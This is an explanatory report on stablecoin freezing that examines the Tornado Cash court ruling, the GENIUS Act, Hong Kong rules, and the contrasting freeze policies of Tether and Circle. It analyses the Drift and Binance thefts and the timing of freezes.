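Six users of Tornado Cash, including Joseph Van Loon, sued the Treasury. They argued that the 1977 law lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest, and that a program nobody owns is not property. A federal trial court in Texas ruled for the Treasury in 2023. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

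Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove the code of its main pools. The appeals court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of these pools, and North Korean hackers could still use them despite the sanctions. The court therefore held that the unchangeable contracts were not property.

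The Treasury also argued that the code counted as a contract or a service, both of which its regulations treat as property. The court rejected this too. A contract requires an agreement between parties, and the court saw the code as a tool people use rather than a service somebody performs for them. The judges acknowledged the harm done by money laundering but said updating the law was Congress's job.

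On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, about two years and seven months after adding it.

*Van Loon* limits what OFAC can designate, not what an issuer can freeze. USDC would easily pass the court's test for property because people own the tokens and Circle can block their use. But the decision weakens Circle's reason for freezing a pool. If the pool itself cannot be designated, the Treasury would have to show that a sanctioned person owns tokens in it, which mixers are designed to make difficult.

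The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it covers only code that nobody can change. Many Ethereum services use contracts that administrators can update, and a court could well treat those contracts as property.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

When OFAC designated Tornado Cash, no US statute required stablecoin issuers to build a freeze function, though Circle already had one. The GENIUS Act makes this ability a condition of issuing a stablecoin in the United States. Under its two central requirements, quoted by Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a licensed issuer must have the technical capabilities, policies and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law, as well as the technology to comply with any "lawful order".

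U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) defines a lawful order narrowly. The order must:

- be final and valid, and come from a court or federal agency acting under federal law
- require the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its stablecoins
- identify the stablecoins or accounts with "reasonable particularity"
- be open to review or appeal

An order to freeze the USDC at one stated address would meet the third condition, but an order to freeze whatever the thieves now hold probably would not. Under the proposed rules, issuers would have to act only on stablecoins or wallets that meet this standard, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026). Issuers would therefore not have to trace stolen money themselves, but the authorities may need another order if the thief moves the tokens to a new address before the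 issuer acts.

Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) notes that a seizure warrant is a lawful order. An email from a detective doesn't qualify because it compels nobody. An issuer may have to obey a temporary state court order under ordinary law, but the order isn't final and often isn't issued under federal law, so it may fall outside the Act's definition of a lawful order. The Act would then be of little help to a victim who wants a quick civil freeze.

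Most stablecoin payments are between people who are not the issuer's customers, in what the proposed rules call the secondary market. Some commenters on the Treasury's plans wanted different obligations for these payments. FinCEN and OFAC received about 450 comments at an earlier stage, and most supported applying anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties to issuers in general.

Under the proposal, the duty to block unlawful transactions and obey orders would extend to the secondary market, but Sidley, another law firm, reads the proposal as not requiring issuers to monitor that market or report suspicious activity there. Circle would therefore have to be able to block any address, but would not have to search for addresses to block. Sanctions are a partial exception, because a US issuer already has to check OFAC's list.

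The U.S. Congress also had to decide how the Act would treat code without an owner. The Act puts duties on exchanges, custodians and other businesses that handle digital assets for customers, which it calls digital asset service providers. It excludes blockchain protocols, their developers, validators, and people who put money into a liquidity pool. This is consistent with the Tornado Cash case, where the designation most clearly affected companies that could obey it.

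### Tether's position under the Act

Tether issues USDT from abroad, so the Act applies to it mainly through US exchanges. A service provider may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless that issuer has the technology to comply with lawful orders and will comply with them. USDT's contract already has the necessary commands, but it is unclear whether Tether will obey every order, including those it disagrees with.

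If Tether refused, US exchanges would have to drop USDT, but people in the US could still use it in some ways. The restriction does not apply to direct transfers between two individuals acting for their own lawful purposes, or to transactions through a wallet in which an individual holds their own tokens.

In August 2026 the Treasury proposed further rules on who may issue, offer and sell stablecoins. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the rules would extend liability under the Act to exchanges and raise new compliance questions for foreign-issued stablecoins. Exchanges would be liable for offering a token whose issuer did not comply, so they would have a strong reason to press Tether for assurances.

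### The state of the rules in late 2026

The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. Paul, Weiss' *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins* explains that the date was to be the earlier of 18 months after the law's enactment and 120 days after the main regulators issued final rules. The regulators were supposed to finish by July 2026, a year after enactment, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, did not issue its final rule until 21 October. The 18-month date applies because 120 days from then is 18 February 2027.

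The OCC's rule covers reserves, redemption, capital and licensing, but not the anti-money-laundering and sanctions requirements that matter most for freezes. Arnold & Porter's *Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026) says the rule reserves those for a separate rulemaking with the Treasury. The OCC (2026) had earlier proposed adding a single paragraph to its own rules that would refer to the Treasury's.

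FinCEN and OFAC proposed that Treasury rule on 10 April 2026, with comments due by 9 June. It was still a proposal in early November, as were the rules of the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* (Keely, 2026) reported on 19 November that the Treasury had sent its anti-money-laundering rule to the White House for final approval. The statute requires issuers to obey lawful orders with or without this rule, but the details of what they must build and document depend on the rule.

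| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | The Act and the OCC's rule take effect; issuing a payment stablecoin in the US without authorisation becomes unlawful, and some restrictions on foreign-issued stablecoins begin |
| 18 July 2028 | Exchanges and other service providers may no longer deal in non-compliant stablecoins |

Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) gives both dates, the first of which leaves little time. National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule* reports that the OCC published its rule without saying when it would begin to accept applications from issuers, though it planned to consider requests to waive the need for prior approval.

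### Hong Kong's licence

Hong Kong's Stablecoins Ordinance took effect on 1 August 2025, almost a year and a half before the US law. According to BlockSec's summary of the main conditions, an issuer that serves the Hong Kong market needs a licence from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, HK$25 million in paid-up capital, reserves that fully match its tokens, and the ability to freeze those tokens. For transfers of HK$8,000 or more, it must also follow the Travel Rule, an international standard that requires financial firms to pass on information about the sender and recipient.

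By July 2026 the authority had granted two licences, neither for USDT. Hong Kong's requirement is similar to the US one, but so far it applies to issuers much smaller than Tether. BlockSec expects the US, Hong Kong and the European Union to converge on common duties, and expects more freezes as a result. BlockSec has a business interest in this forecast, but the laws already passed are consistent with its prediction of common duties.

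### A malfunction that is not a crime

All of these laws are written for cases where someone has done something wrong. Suppose instead that a bug in a company's payroll program pays every employee's salary a hundred times in USDC. Nobody has stolen anything, but the company wants the payments to stop and the money to stay where it is.

A sanctions designation would not help with a payroll bug, because the bug fits none of the sanctions programmes. The order that OFAC used against Tornado Cash covers cyber-enabled activity from abroad that poses a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy and has the purpose or effect of misappropriating money or information on a significant scale. Other programmes target governments, terrorists, drug traffickers and the like.

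Investigators could not get a seizure warrant either, at least at first, because they would have no crime to describe to the judge. They might have one if an employee knowingly spent the extra money, but by then the money would be gone.

The GENIUS Act does not fill this gap. It requires issuers to block only transactions that violate the law, and a mistaken payment usually doesn't. The Act would ensure that Circle had the tools to stop the payments but would not require it to use them.

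Someone who receives money by mistake generally has to give it back, and a civil court can freeze the money while the parties argue about how much is owed. This does not require a crime, but there must be a claimant and an identifiable recipient, and the process takes at least a day or two. It suits one large mistaken transfer better than thousands of small ones, and it is too slow to stop a program that is still sending payments. The same would be true if an AI agent were making the mistaken payments.

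The remaining legal ground is the issuer's terms of service. The easiest request for Circle to grant would be a freeze on the company's own address, since the company would be asking to block its own money. Circle would have to check that the request came from the company, because a rival or blackmailer could also want to stop its payments. Freezing the employees' addresses would be much harder to justify, because Circle would have only the company's word that the payments were a mistake and no court order to show if an employee sued. The freeze would also block savings the employees already had at those addresses.

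## When Tether and Circle decide to freeze

Issuers decide for themselves whether to freeze an address when neither a court nor a sanctions list requires it, and the two largest have taken different positions. Tether freezes addresses when police ask it to, and sometimes before anyone asks. Circle has long said it freezes an address only if a law or a legal order requires it. It kept to this policy in April 2026, while thieves moved about $232 million in stolen USDC through Circle's transfer system.

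### Tether acts on requests and on its own judgement

Tether reserves the right in its terms of service to freeze addresses when ordered to, or "on a voluntary basis if this appears reasonable and necessary to us" (quoted in The Block's *Tether freezes $182 million in USDT tied to five Tron addresses*, 2026). It does not wait for a court case, although the wording elsewhere on its website suggests one, describing its ability to freeze USDT "following appropriate legal proceedings and risk assessments".

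Tether has no published step-by-step policy. BlockSec pieced the practice together from Tether's statements and the public record of freezes, and describes three routes to a freeze:

- An agency asks for it. Tether accepts a verified request that comes from an official email domain and cites legal grounds. In urgent cases it has acted on an informal email and received the paperwork later.
- OFAC lists the address. Tether then freezes it without waiting for a request.
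- Tether or a partner identifies the address. One source of such leads is the T3 Financial Crime Unit, which Tether set up in 2024 with the Tron network and TRM Labs, a company that traces money on blockchains.

BlockSec counted more than 275 agencies in 59 jurisdictions that can make these requests, and Tether now claims more than 360 in 73 countries, according to The Paypers. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide from the law firm EMM Legal, notes that the requests often arrive before any formal proceedings have begun. The holder gets no warning or chance to object beforehand.

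It is unclear how many freezes come from each route. BlockSec's analysis of 2025 calls agency requests the most common route, but its later guide attributes the largest group of frozen addresses to Tether's own monitoring. The published numbers fit either claim. Tether handled about 900 requests over three years and froze 7,268 addresses over roughly the same period, which is about eight addresses per request, but a single request can name dozens.

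Tether used to be more cautious about freezing addresses. It defended its decision not to freeze the Tornado Cash addresses in 2022 by arguing that acting before the police asked could alert suspects. In December 2023, it changed its policy on sanctioned wallets and initially froze 161 of them, according to Blockworks' *16 months later, Tether finally bends to OFAC*. The T3 unit then extended the practice to addresses that no government had yet listed.

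### Circle waits for a law or an order

Circle begins its *Stablecoin Access Denial Policy* from the opposite end. It "will not deny access to individual addresses" except in two situations.

One reason for Circle to freeze an address is a law, regulation or legal order from an authority with jurisdiction over the company. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* describes the authorities as US or French. Circle also reserves the right to object to an order if the address holds a platform's mixed funds and a freeze would threaten the stablecoin. It could use this right to contest an order against a shared pool.

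Circle's other ground for freezing is a threat to the "security, integrity, or reliability" of the stablecoin network, which it judges "in its sole discretion". Its example is a thief who steals the key for creating USDC and issues unauthorised tokens. A large theft from someone else's exchange is a different kind of event, but Circle could probably use its discretion to call that a threat to the network's integrity too. So when Circle declines to freeze funds from an ordinary theft, it is partly choosing how to read its own policy.

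The rule dates back to at least 2020, when The Block described the same two exceptions. At the time, a body called Centre managed USDC, and a majority of its three managers had to approve each freeze. One of the three was Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive.

Circle's public statements leave some doubt about whether a request from police is enough for it to freeze funds. Circle wrote in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) that it freezes funds only when "legally compelled by an appropriate authority, through lawful process". Three days later, PYMNTS's *Circle CEO Defends Company’s Response to Stablecoin Hacks* (2026) quoted Allaire saying that Circle could freeze a wallet "at the direction of law enforcement or the courts". Allaire's wording could cover a police request without a court order, which the company's earlier wording seems to exclude.

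In practice, Circle seems to have applied the stricter version, at least until mid-2026. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes a January 2026 letter in which New York prosecutors told US senators that Circle had denied police requests that came without a court order. Scott Simons, a Milwaukee County detective, told ICIJ that he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined a request or the court order came too late.

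Circle can act quickly once a court orders a freeze. In August 2025 a county court in Wisconsin ordered it to freeze about 381,000 USDC that a scammer had taken from a local resident, and Circle did so immediately. A judge later ordered Circle to cancel those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff, but Circle said it lacked the technical ability and that the court lacked jurisdiction. Prosecutors charged the company with a misdemeanour, a charge Circle calls meritless.

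### The Drift theft

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain for derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of another asset. On 1 April 2026, attackers whom investigators link to North Korea stole about $285 million from it.

The attackers had prepared for months. *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that they approached Drift's staff at a cryptocurrency conference in late 2025, posing as a trading firm that wanted to build on the exchange. They gradually won enough trust to get deeper access to its systems. Gizmodo reports that they obtained private keys through this deception and other techniques, then emptied Drift in 12 minutes.

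The attackers exchanged many kinds of stolen tokens for USDC, then moved about $232 million from Solana to Ethereum through Circle's Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol. The transfers took several hours, according to PYMNTS. Circle did not freeze the addresses at either end, though it could have.

About 81% of the total loss passed through Circle's system, so a freeze during those hours could have held most of the stolen value. The attackers chose a token that its issuer could freeze, perhaps because they expected Circle to do nothing or because they needed the most widely traded dollar token on Solana. Kubinec puts the supply there at about $8.1 billion in USDC and $3 billion in USDT.

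On 3 April ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, published a list of fifteen cases since 2022 in which he says Circle took minimal action against illicit funds. He puts the total at more than $420 million and calls the cases "alleged compliance failures".

The total is also hard to interpret. Gizmodo describes it as the combined losses from incidents that include Drift and Cetus, the exchange on the Sui blockchain. But Drift lost about $285 million, and Sui froze $162 million taken from Cetus. Those two amounts alone add up to about $447 million. ZachXBT was probably counting only the USDC that he thinks Circle could have stopped. If so, Drift would account for more than half of his total, and the other fourteen cases would average about $13 million.

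Allaire answered the criticism at a press conference in Seoul. He said Circle had a "very, very clear performance obligation under the law", and that a private company freezing funds at its own discretion would create a "moral quandary". He did not dispute that Circle could technically freeze funds.

The California law firm Gibbs Mura filed a class action against Circle on behalf of people who lost money in the Drift hack. According to CryptoPotato's *Analyst Defends Circle’s No-Freeze Stance on $280M Drift Hack Funds*, the suit claims that Circle aided the hackers by letting them use its transfer protocol and that it had a duty to recognise the harm and freeze the assets. Jacob Robinson, a legal commentator, doubted that the suit would succeed but said that a win could expose any bridge operator.

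Tether used the opportunity to put up $127.5 million in loans and grants for Drift's recovery, and Drift announced that it would settle trades in USDT instead of USDC when it reopened. Across Solana, Kubinec found only a marginal fall in USDC and a marginal rise in USDT in the following day. One day is too short to tell whether Circle lost customers because of its decision.

### Whether an issuer should freeze on suspicion

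Circle's defenders argue that holders need to know in advance when they can lose access to their money. Lorenzo Valente, research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, told critics that institutions build on USDC because Circle cannot empty an account whenever it likes. He argued that if Circle gave in to pressure on social media once, any loud enough group could try the same thing. Omid Malekan of Columbia Business School similarly argued that under a discretionary rule, the decision of one executive at one company would replace law.

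Valente also warned about mistakes. He described the Drift attack as market manipulation rather than straightforward theft, and noted that some aggressive trading strategies are legal. The argument is weak in Drift's case if the attackers obtained private keys by deception, as Gizmodo reports. It is more persuasive when someone has used an exchange's own rules in a way its designers did not expect, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it was a crime.

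A freeze could also affect people who received stolen tokens without knowing it. Valente says traders and people who supply money to exchanges can end up with these tokens within minutes, and might sue if Circle froze their addresses. This is mainly an argument against freezing late, because in the first minutes the thief may still hold nearly everything, so a quick freeze would affect few other people.

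One advantage of Tether's rule is speed. Its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, says the company combines monitoring with direct coordination with police "to stop funds before they can move" (Tether, 2026). Simons's account from Milwaukee supports the need for speed, since a court order is of little use if the money has gone by the time a judge signs it.

A short mistaken freeze also tends to cost far less than a failure to freeze stolen funds. If an issuer freezes $100 million on suspicion and lifts the freeze three days later because the holder was innocent, the holder has lost about $41,000 in interest at 5% a year. If the holder was a thief and the issuer did nothing, the victims may have lost the whole $100 million. By this simple estimate, a short freeze is worthwhile even if most suspicions are wrong. However, a business that could not pay its debts for three days might lose far more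 than interest, and the estimate does not hold at all if the freeze lasts for months.

Governments could also abuse Tether's willingness to freeze funds at their request. Tether accepts requests from police in dozens of countries, whose laws differ and whose courts are not equally independent. According to Gizmodo, it froze more than $500 million for Turkish authorities investigating an illegal gambling and money-laundering ring, though gambling is lawful in many places where USDT circulates. A government could also describe an opponent's savings as the proceeds of crime, and Tether would have to judge the request without hearing from the holder. Circle says that its own rule on freezes protects users from "arbitrary or politically motivated interference".

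Waiting for a court does not guarantee a careful decision, though. A few days before the Drift theft, Circle froze 16 business wallets under a sealed order in a civil case, and ZachXBT criticised that too. Valente accused him of inconsistency, but someone can want both quick freezes of obvious thefts and more care with operating businesses. Still, the two complaints show why a company might prefer to let a judge take the blame.

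The New York prosecutors suspect a financial motive. Circle earns interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens, so they argue that it profits by freezing stolen USDC and not returning it. This may help to explain the disputes over returning money, but it cannot explain why Circle refuses to freeze, since by the same logic Circle would gain from freezing more. The interest would also be small relative to Circle's income. The researcher Yury Serov, cited by ICIJ, counted at least 119 million frozen USDC. At 4%, that would earn about $5 million a year, compared with Circle's $865 million in revenue and reserve income for a single quarter.

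Legal risk is a more plausible motive. The holder may sue an issuer that freezes the wrong address, and after Drift, victims may also sue an issuer that does nothing. Gabriel Shapiro, a cryptocurrency lawyer, wrote that if he were Circle's lawyer he "would not advise them any differently". A court order gives Circle a defence against the holder. Tether may get some protection from its broader terms of service, but it accepts a risk that Circle has preferred to avoid.

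### How much each company has frozen

The difference between the two rules is visible in the totals, although the published counts measure different things.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSec | 2025 | USDT on Ethereum and Tron, each address once | $1.26 billion at 4,163 addresses |
| BlockSec | 2023–2025 | USDT, from blockchain records | $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses |
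| AMLBot, cited by The Block | 2023–2025 | Both tokens | $109 million in USDC, and about 30 times as much in USDT |
| Tether | Up to April 2026 | Assets frozen in cooperation with law enforcement | More than $4.4 billion |
| Tether, cited by The Paypers | Up to about the end of October 2026 | USDT at secondary-market addresses, including money from the Binance theft | More than $7 billion |

BlockSec built its 2025 figures from the USDT contracts' public logs. Three addresses on Tron had more than one entry, and BlockSec counted only the first for each. It left out other blockchains, where much less USDT circulates.

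A typical freeze catches little money, so the number of frozen addresses can be misleading. In BlockSec's data, 1,404 of the 4,163 addresses were empty when Tether froze them. The average balance was about $300,000, but the median was between $1,000 and $10,000, and 275 addresses held three quarters of the money. In an earlier BlockSec analysis, the holders of 54% of blacklisted addresses had moved most of their funds before the freeze. Even an issuer that does not wait for a court is often too late to catch the money. Freezing an empty address can still be useful because it prevents the holder from using that address again.

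AMLBot's comparison and BlockSec's count agree well, since 30 times $109 million is about $3.3 billion. Some of the gap between the companies reflects their size. At the time, about two and a half times as much USDT as USDC was in circulation, so Tether had frozen roughly 12 times as much for each dollar of its token in circulation. Criminals may also prefer USDT, particularly on Tron, where fees are low, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the companies' rules rather than from who uses each token.

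Tether's own totals are larger than BlockSec's, mostly because they cover a longer period. They include everything Tether has ever frozen, so they do not fall when Tether destroys tokens or lifts a freeze. Outsiders can check the blockchain records but not how Tether categorizes freezes. The total of more than $7 billion includes over $1.5 billion from the Binance theft. The remaining $5.5 billion or so is close to the $5.69 billion that BlockSec found at frozen addresses on Ethereum and Tron in July, although Tether and BlockSec may count destroyed tokens differently.

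After the Binance theft, Circle froze about $1.17 billion in USDC, according to The Block's *DOJ seeks $1.17 billion in USDC tied to Binance hack* (2026). Adding the 119 million USDC in Serov's earlier count brings Circle's total to roughly $1.3 billion. Tether's total is now about five times as large as Circle's, down from 30 times.

### Freezing Iran's money before the sanctions

On 23 April 2026, Tether announced that it had frozen $344 million at two addresses on the Tron blockchain, which held about $212.9 million and $131.3 million. BeInCrypto's *Tether Freezes $344 Million USDT on Tron in OFAC Coordination* called the freeze Tether's largest single action to date. Tether said that several US authorities had shared information about unlawful activity at the addresses. The next day, OFAC designated them as belonging to Iran's central bank.

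The authorities told Tether about the addresses before OFAC published them, so the holders had no chance to see them on the public sanctions list and try to move the money before the freeze. BlockSec describes a similar case in which Tether froze 17 addresses linked to Hamas before the seizure orders became public.

Under its rule as it stood in April, Circle would have needed a sealed court order or some other legal demand to freeze the funds on 23 April, because no designation existed yet. Tether only needed to believe the officials. For a day, its freeze of $344 million rested on information that the public could not see. If OFAC had decided against the designation, Tether would have had to lift the freeze or defend it under its own terms.

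Tether puts its Iran-linked freezes for the year at nearly $550 million. The April action and the four addresses it froze in July add up to about $474 million, so the total presumably includes smaller freezes.

Despite this cooperation, Tether drew criticism in a September 2026 report by US Senator Richard Blumenthal, which pointed to USDT addresses linked to Iran. According to The Paypers, Tether replied that it had frozen 99% of the listed addresses before Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, tagged them as Iranian. It called the coverage of the report a misinformation campaign.

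Even if Tether's figure is correct, it is only a partial answer. Chainalysis may have tagged an address long after Iranian money began to pass through it, so Tether could have frozen it before the tag and still been months late. The figure also counts addresses rather than dollars. An address that Tether froze after the holder had emptied it would count as a success, and the remaining 1% of addresses could have handled a large share of the money. Tether would have a stronger defence if it published how much USDT each address had sent before the freeze.

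### Circle freezes without a court order in October

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. Without waiting for a court order, Circle froze the stolen USDC it could identify. Prosecutors obtained their first restraining order two weeks later, on 12 November. Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack* reports that, according to the government's complaint, Circle had restricted the addresses voluntarily.

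This seems to break with the position Circle took after Drift, but one possible explanation is that Circle acted on a request from law enforcement, which Allaire's wording in April would allow. In the announcement reproduced in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*, a Secret Service official said investigators worked to "identify and freeze stolen funds within minutes of the hack". The agency cannot itself freeze USDC, so it presumably contacted Circle. In that case, "voluntarily" may mean only that no court had compelled the company.

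Circle may also have concluded that sanctions law required a freeze. The Lazarus Group has been on OFAC's list since 2019, and US authorities attribute the Binance theft to it. If Circle had good reason to suspect the group at the time, it would have risked a penalty by letting the money move. But the same reasoning could have applied to Drift, where the suspects were also North Korean. The difference might be how soon the authorities told Circle whom they suspected.

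Or Circle may have used its discretion. A theft of this size could plausibly threaten confidence in USDC, which would bring it under the exception for threats to the network. After months of criticism and a lawsuit, Circle also had reason to interpret that exception more broadly than it had in April.

New legal protection is a less likely explanation. After the Drift hack, Circle asked lawmakers for a safe harbor, a rule that would shield an issuer from liability if it froze an address in good faith and the suspicion turned out to be wrong (Bankless, *Circle CEO defends response to Drift hack, requests liability carveout*). Blockworks' *Frozone of DeFi* explains that Allaire regarded such protection as a condition for freezing proactively. Circle said in April that the necessary legal frameworks "do not yet fully exist" and proposed creating them through the GENIUS Act and the CLARITY Act,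 a wider bill on cryptocurrency markets.

The GENIUS Act could not have protected a freeze in October, because it does not take effect until January 2027. There was probably no other legal protection either, since neither The Block nor Coin Insider mentions a safe harbor in its account of the complaint, and prosecutors would have had little need to call the freeze voluntary if a new law had governed it.

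The courts became involved after the freeze. Besides the US restraining order, a court in Abu Dhabi ordered 18 firms, including Circle, to keep tokens from the theft frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). Circle has agreed to issue replacement USDC to the US government if a court orders forfeiture. Tether has worked this way for years, freezing tokens first and leaving the courts to decide who owns them.

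One case is not enough to tell whether Circle has adopted Tether's rule. The Binance theft was very large, the victim was well known, and federal investigators were involved almost immediately. A theft of a few million dollars from a small exchange would be a better test, because Circle might then have only the victim's account to rely on.

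## How quickly a freeze takes effect: the Binance theft of October 2026

Tether and Circle both froze stolen tokens on 29 October 2026 without waiting for a court. By then the thieves had exchanged about $786 million of Binance's stablecoins for coins that neither company can freeze. The delay before the freezes gave them time to do this. It lasted between half an hour and an hour, depending on which event it is measured from and whose account is accurate.

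### From the first transfer to the freeze

Five things have to happen before a freeze takes effect:

1. Noticing. The victim, a monitoring company or a stranger watching the blockchain has to realise that something is wrong. A thief with a stolen key produces valid signatures, so each transfer looks normal by itself. Its size or destination is usually what gives it away.
2. Attributing. Someone has to work out which addresses the thief controls. This is easy while the money is still at the first address and gets harder with every further transfer. A mistake at this stage freezes a stranger's money.
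3. Deciding. The issuer has to satisfy itself that the report is genuine and that it has grounds to act. If it insists on a court order, the court's time is part of the delay.
4. Signing. The people who hold the issuer's keys have to approve the command.
5. Recording. A block producer has to include the command in the ledger. On Ethereum this can take as little as twelve seconds.

Outsiders can measure only the last two stages, because the first three happen in offices and chat groups. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai et al., 2026) measured those two stages for USDT and USDC on Ethereum. Circle can freeze an address with a single transaction, but Tether needs several because one keyholder submits the freeze and others then have to confirm it. The paper found 116 cases in which a substantial sum left an address between Tether's submission and the moment the freeze took effect.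 The median gap in those cases was 5.3 hours, and the outflows totaled $73.7 million.

Tether's usual gap may be shorter than 5.3 hours, because these cases were selected for money having left, and such cases tend to have long gaps, which give money more time to leave. Still, 5.3 hours is a long delay after the company has decided to act.

Recording is normally the shortest stage, but it can go wrong too. Eight of Tether's freeze transactions failed between October 2021 and February 2024 because Tether had not allowed enough gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Another freeze was delayed by more than three hours because its fee was too low, and 100,000 USDT left the address in the meantime. An issuer can prevent both problems fairly cheaply by setting a generous fee.

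### What each minute costs

The money lost before a freeze depends on how fast it is leaving and for how long:

loss before the freeze ≈ outflow rate × freeze delay

The outflow rate here is the amount per minute that moves beyond the reach of the freeze, not the rate at which the victim loses money. If a thief takes 100 million USDT and leaves it at his own address, the victim has lost the full amount, but the outflow rate is zero because Tether can still freeze all of it.

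Suppose a thief holds $500 million in USDT and converts $2 million of it into ether each minute. If the freeze takes 45 minutes, he converts $90 million and Tether freezes the other $410 million. Each minute saved at any stage reduces the amount he gets by $2 million, so he gets $20 million less if Tether's keyholders take five minutes to sign instead of fifteen.

The loss cannot exceed the balance, however. At $2 million a minute, a thief would empty the $500 million address in 250 minutes, a little over four hours, so a signing gap of 5.3 hours would by itself be long enough for him to take everything. The rate also changes during a theft, because a thief who expects a freeze will hurry but may run out of buyers at a reasonable price.

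Wu and colleagues report that at least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses frozen on Ethereum up to August 2025 were already empty when the freeze took effect. These shares are based on 1,990 USDT addresses and 123 USDC addresses that had held the token at some point and whose freezes the issuers had not later lifted. BlockSec reports that about a third of the USDT addresses frozen in 2025 were empty, but its count also covers Tron and may include addresses that never held USDT.

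The higher USDC share is a little surprising, since Circle can sign a freeze faster. Circle may lose more time deciding, because it has usually waited for a legal order. But the USDC figure is based on only 23 empty addresses, and the two tokens may attract different kinds of criminals.

The same data suggest that the early stages usually matter more than the late ones. About $1.55 billion in USDT left the addresses between 88 days and 26.5 hours before the freeze. Another $151 million left between 26.5 hours and four minutes before it, and about $26 million left in the final four minutes, in nine cases. Some of the earlier transfers may have been unrelated to a coming freeze. Even so, faster signatures alone would not have stopped transfers made weeks before anyone at Tether submitted a freeze.

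A large theft from an exchange is different because the victim can tell within minutes that something is wrong, and the thief has little time to spread the money out.

### The first hour of the theft

An exchange keeps some of its customers' money in hot wallets, which stay online so it can pay withdrawals quickly. The thieves spent months working their way to the system that signs withdrawals from Binance's hot wallets, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026), which summarises the exchange's report. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. TRM Labs concludes that Binance's system signed the transfers, so they were valid under the blockchains' rules.

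Crypto Valley Journal put together a timeline from the findings of TRM and Elliptic, another company that traces money on blockchains. The times below are in UTC.

| Time | What happened | Minutes since the first outflow |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05 | XRP begins to leave Binance; by 20:09 the thieves have 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million | 0 |
| Just after 20:10 | They take 970,500 SOL, worth about $96 million | 5 |
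| 20:20 | They take 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.47 billion, and 612.7 million USDT on Tron | 15 |
| 20:24 | A single Ethereum transaction takes about $2.5 billion, including some 1.6 billion USDT | 19 |
| About 21:04 | Tether and Circle have frozen roughly $1.8 billion | 59 |
| About 23:05 | A second wave takes about $38 million on Avalanche and Polygon | 180 |
| 00:10, 30 October | Binance cuts off the thieves' access to the Ethereum wallet they emptied at 20:24 | 245 |

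The thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes. They then had minutes to convert their stablecoins, whereas the Drift thieves had hours.

### Three clocks for one freeze

The table's time of 21:04 is an estimate, made by adding 40 minutes to 20:24, when the main Ethereum transfers began. Head Topics' *Binance Hackers Lose US$119 Million as Traders Profit from Price Gaps* cites TRM as saying that Tether and Circle froze roughly $1.8 billion about 40 minutes after those transfers began. Crypto Valley Journal puts the first freezes about an hour after the outflows began at 20:05, or at about 21:05.

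Tether said it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes of the incident, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. That would mean the freeze happened by 20:35 if Tether counted from the first outflow, or by 20:54 if it counted from the Ethereum theft. Both times are earlier than the other accounts allow.

Tether may have started timing when it heard about the theft. If so, it heard at about 20:34, ten minutes after the Ethereum transaction, and then took half an hour to freeze the tokens. Tether may instead have rounded in its own favour. The USDT contracts record the time of every freeze, so anyone can check the times, and Tether could settle the question by publishing the transactions it is counting.

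In the formula, the delay starts when the first stablecoins leave, at 20:20 on Tron and 20:24 on Ethereum, so it was about 40 to 45 minutes. A company that counts from when someone phones it leaves out the earlier time, which the thieves can also use.

### Where the time went

Nobody outside the companies can divide those 40 minutes exactly among the five stages, but the public record rules some explanations out.

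The thieves' addresses were probably identified quickly, because the money went straight to them from Binance's wallets and anyone who knew about the theft could see which addresses to freeze. Identifying the thieves took longer. The FBI named the North Korean group TraderTraitor on 31 October, two days later, according to The Block, and published a list of 608 Ethereum addresses, 19 bitcoin addresses and one Solana address. The list had no Tron addresses, although Tether froze 378.7 million USDT on Tron. An issuer that needed an official list would have been two days late on Ethereum and would have had no basis for freezing funds on Tron.

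Signing was also much faster than in the cases Wu and colleagues measured, where the median gap was 5.3 hours. Tether's keyholders had to approve its freezes within the same 40 minutes or so. This shows that the multisig does not require such a long gap. Tether can presumably gather its keyholders quickly when a billion dollars is at stake, though it may not do so for a few thousand.

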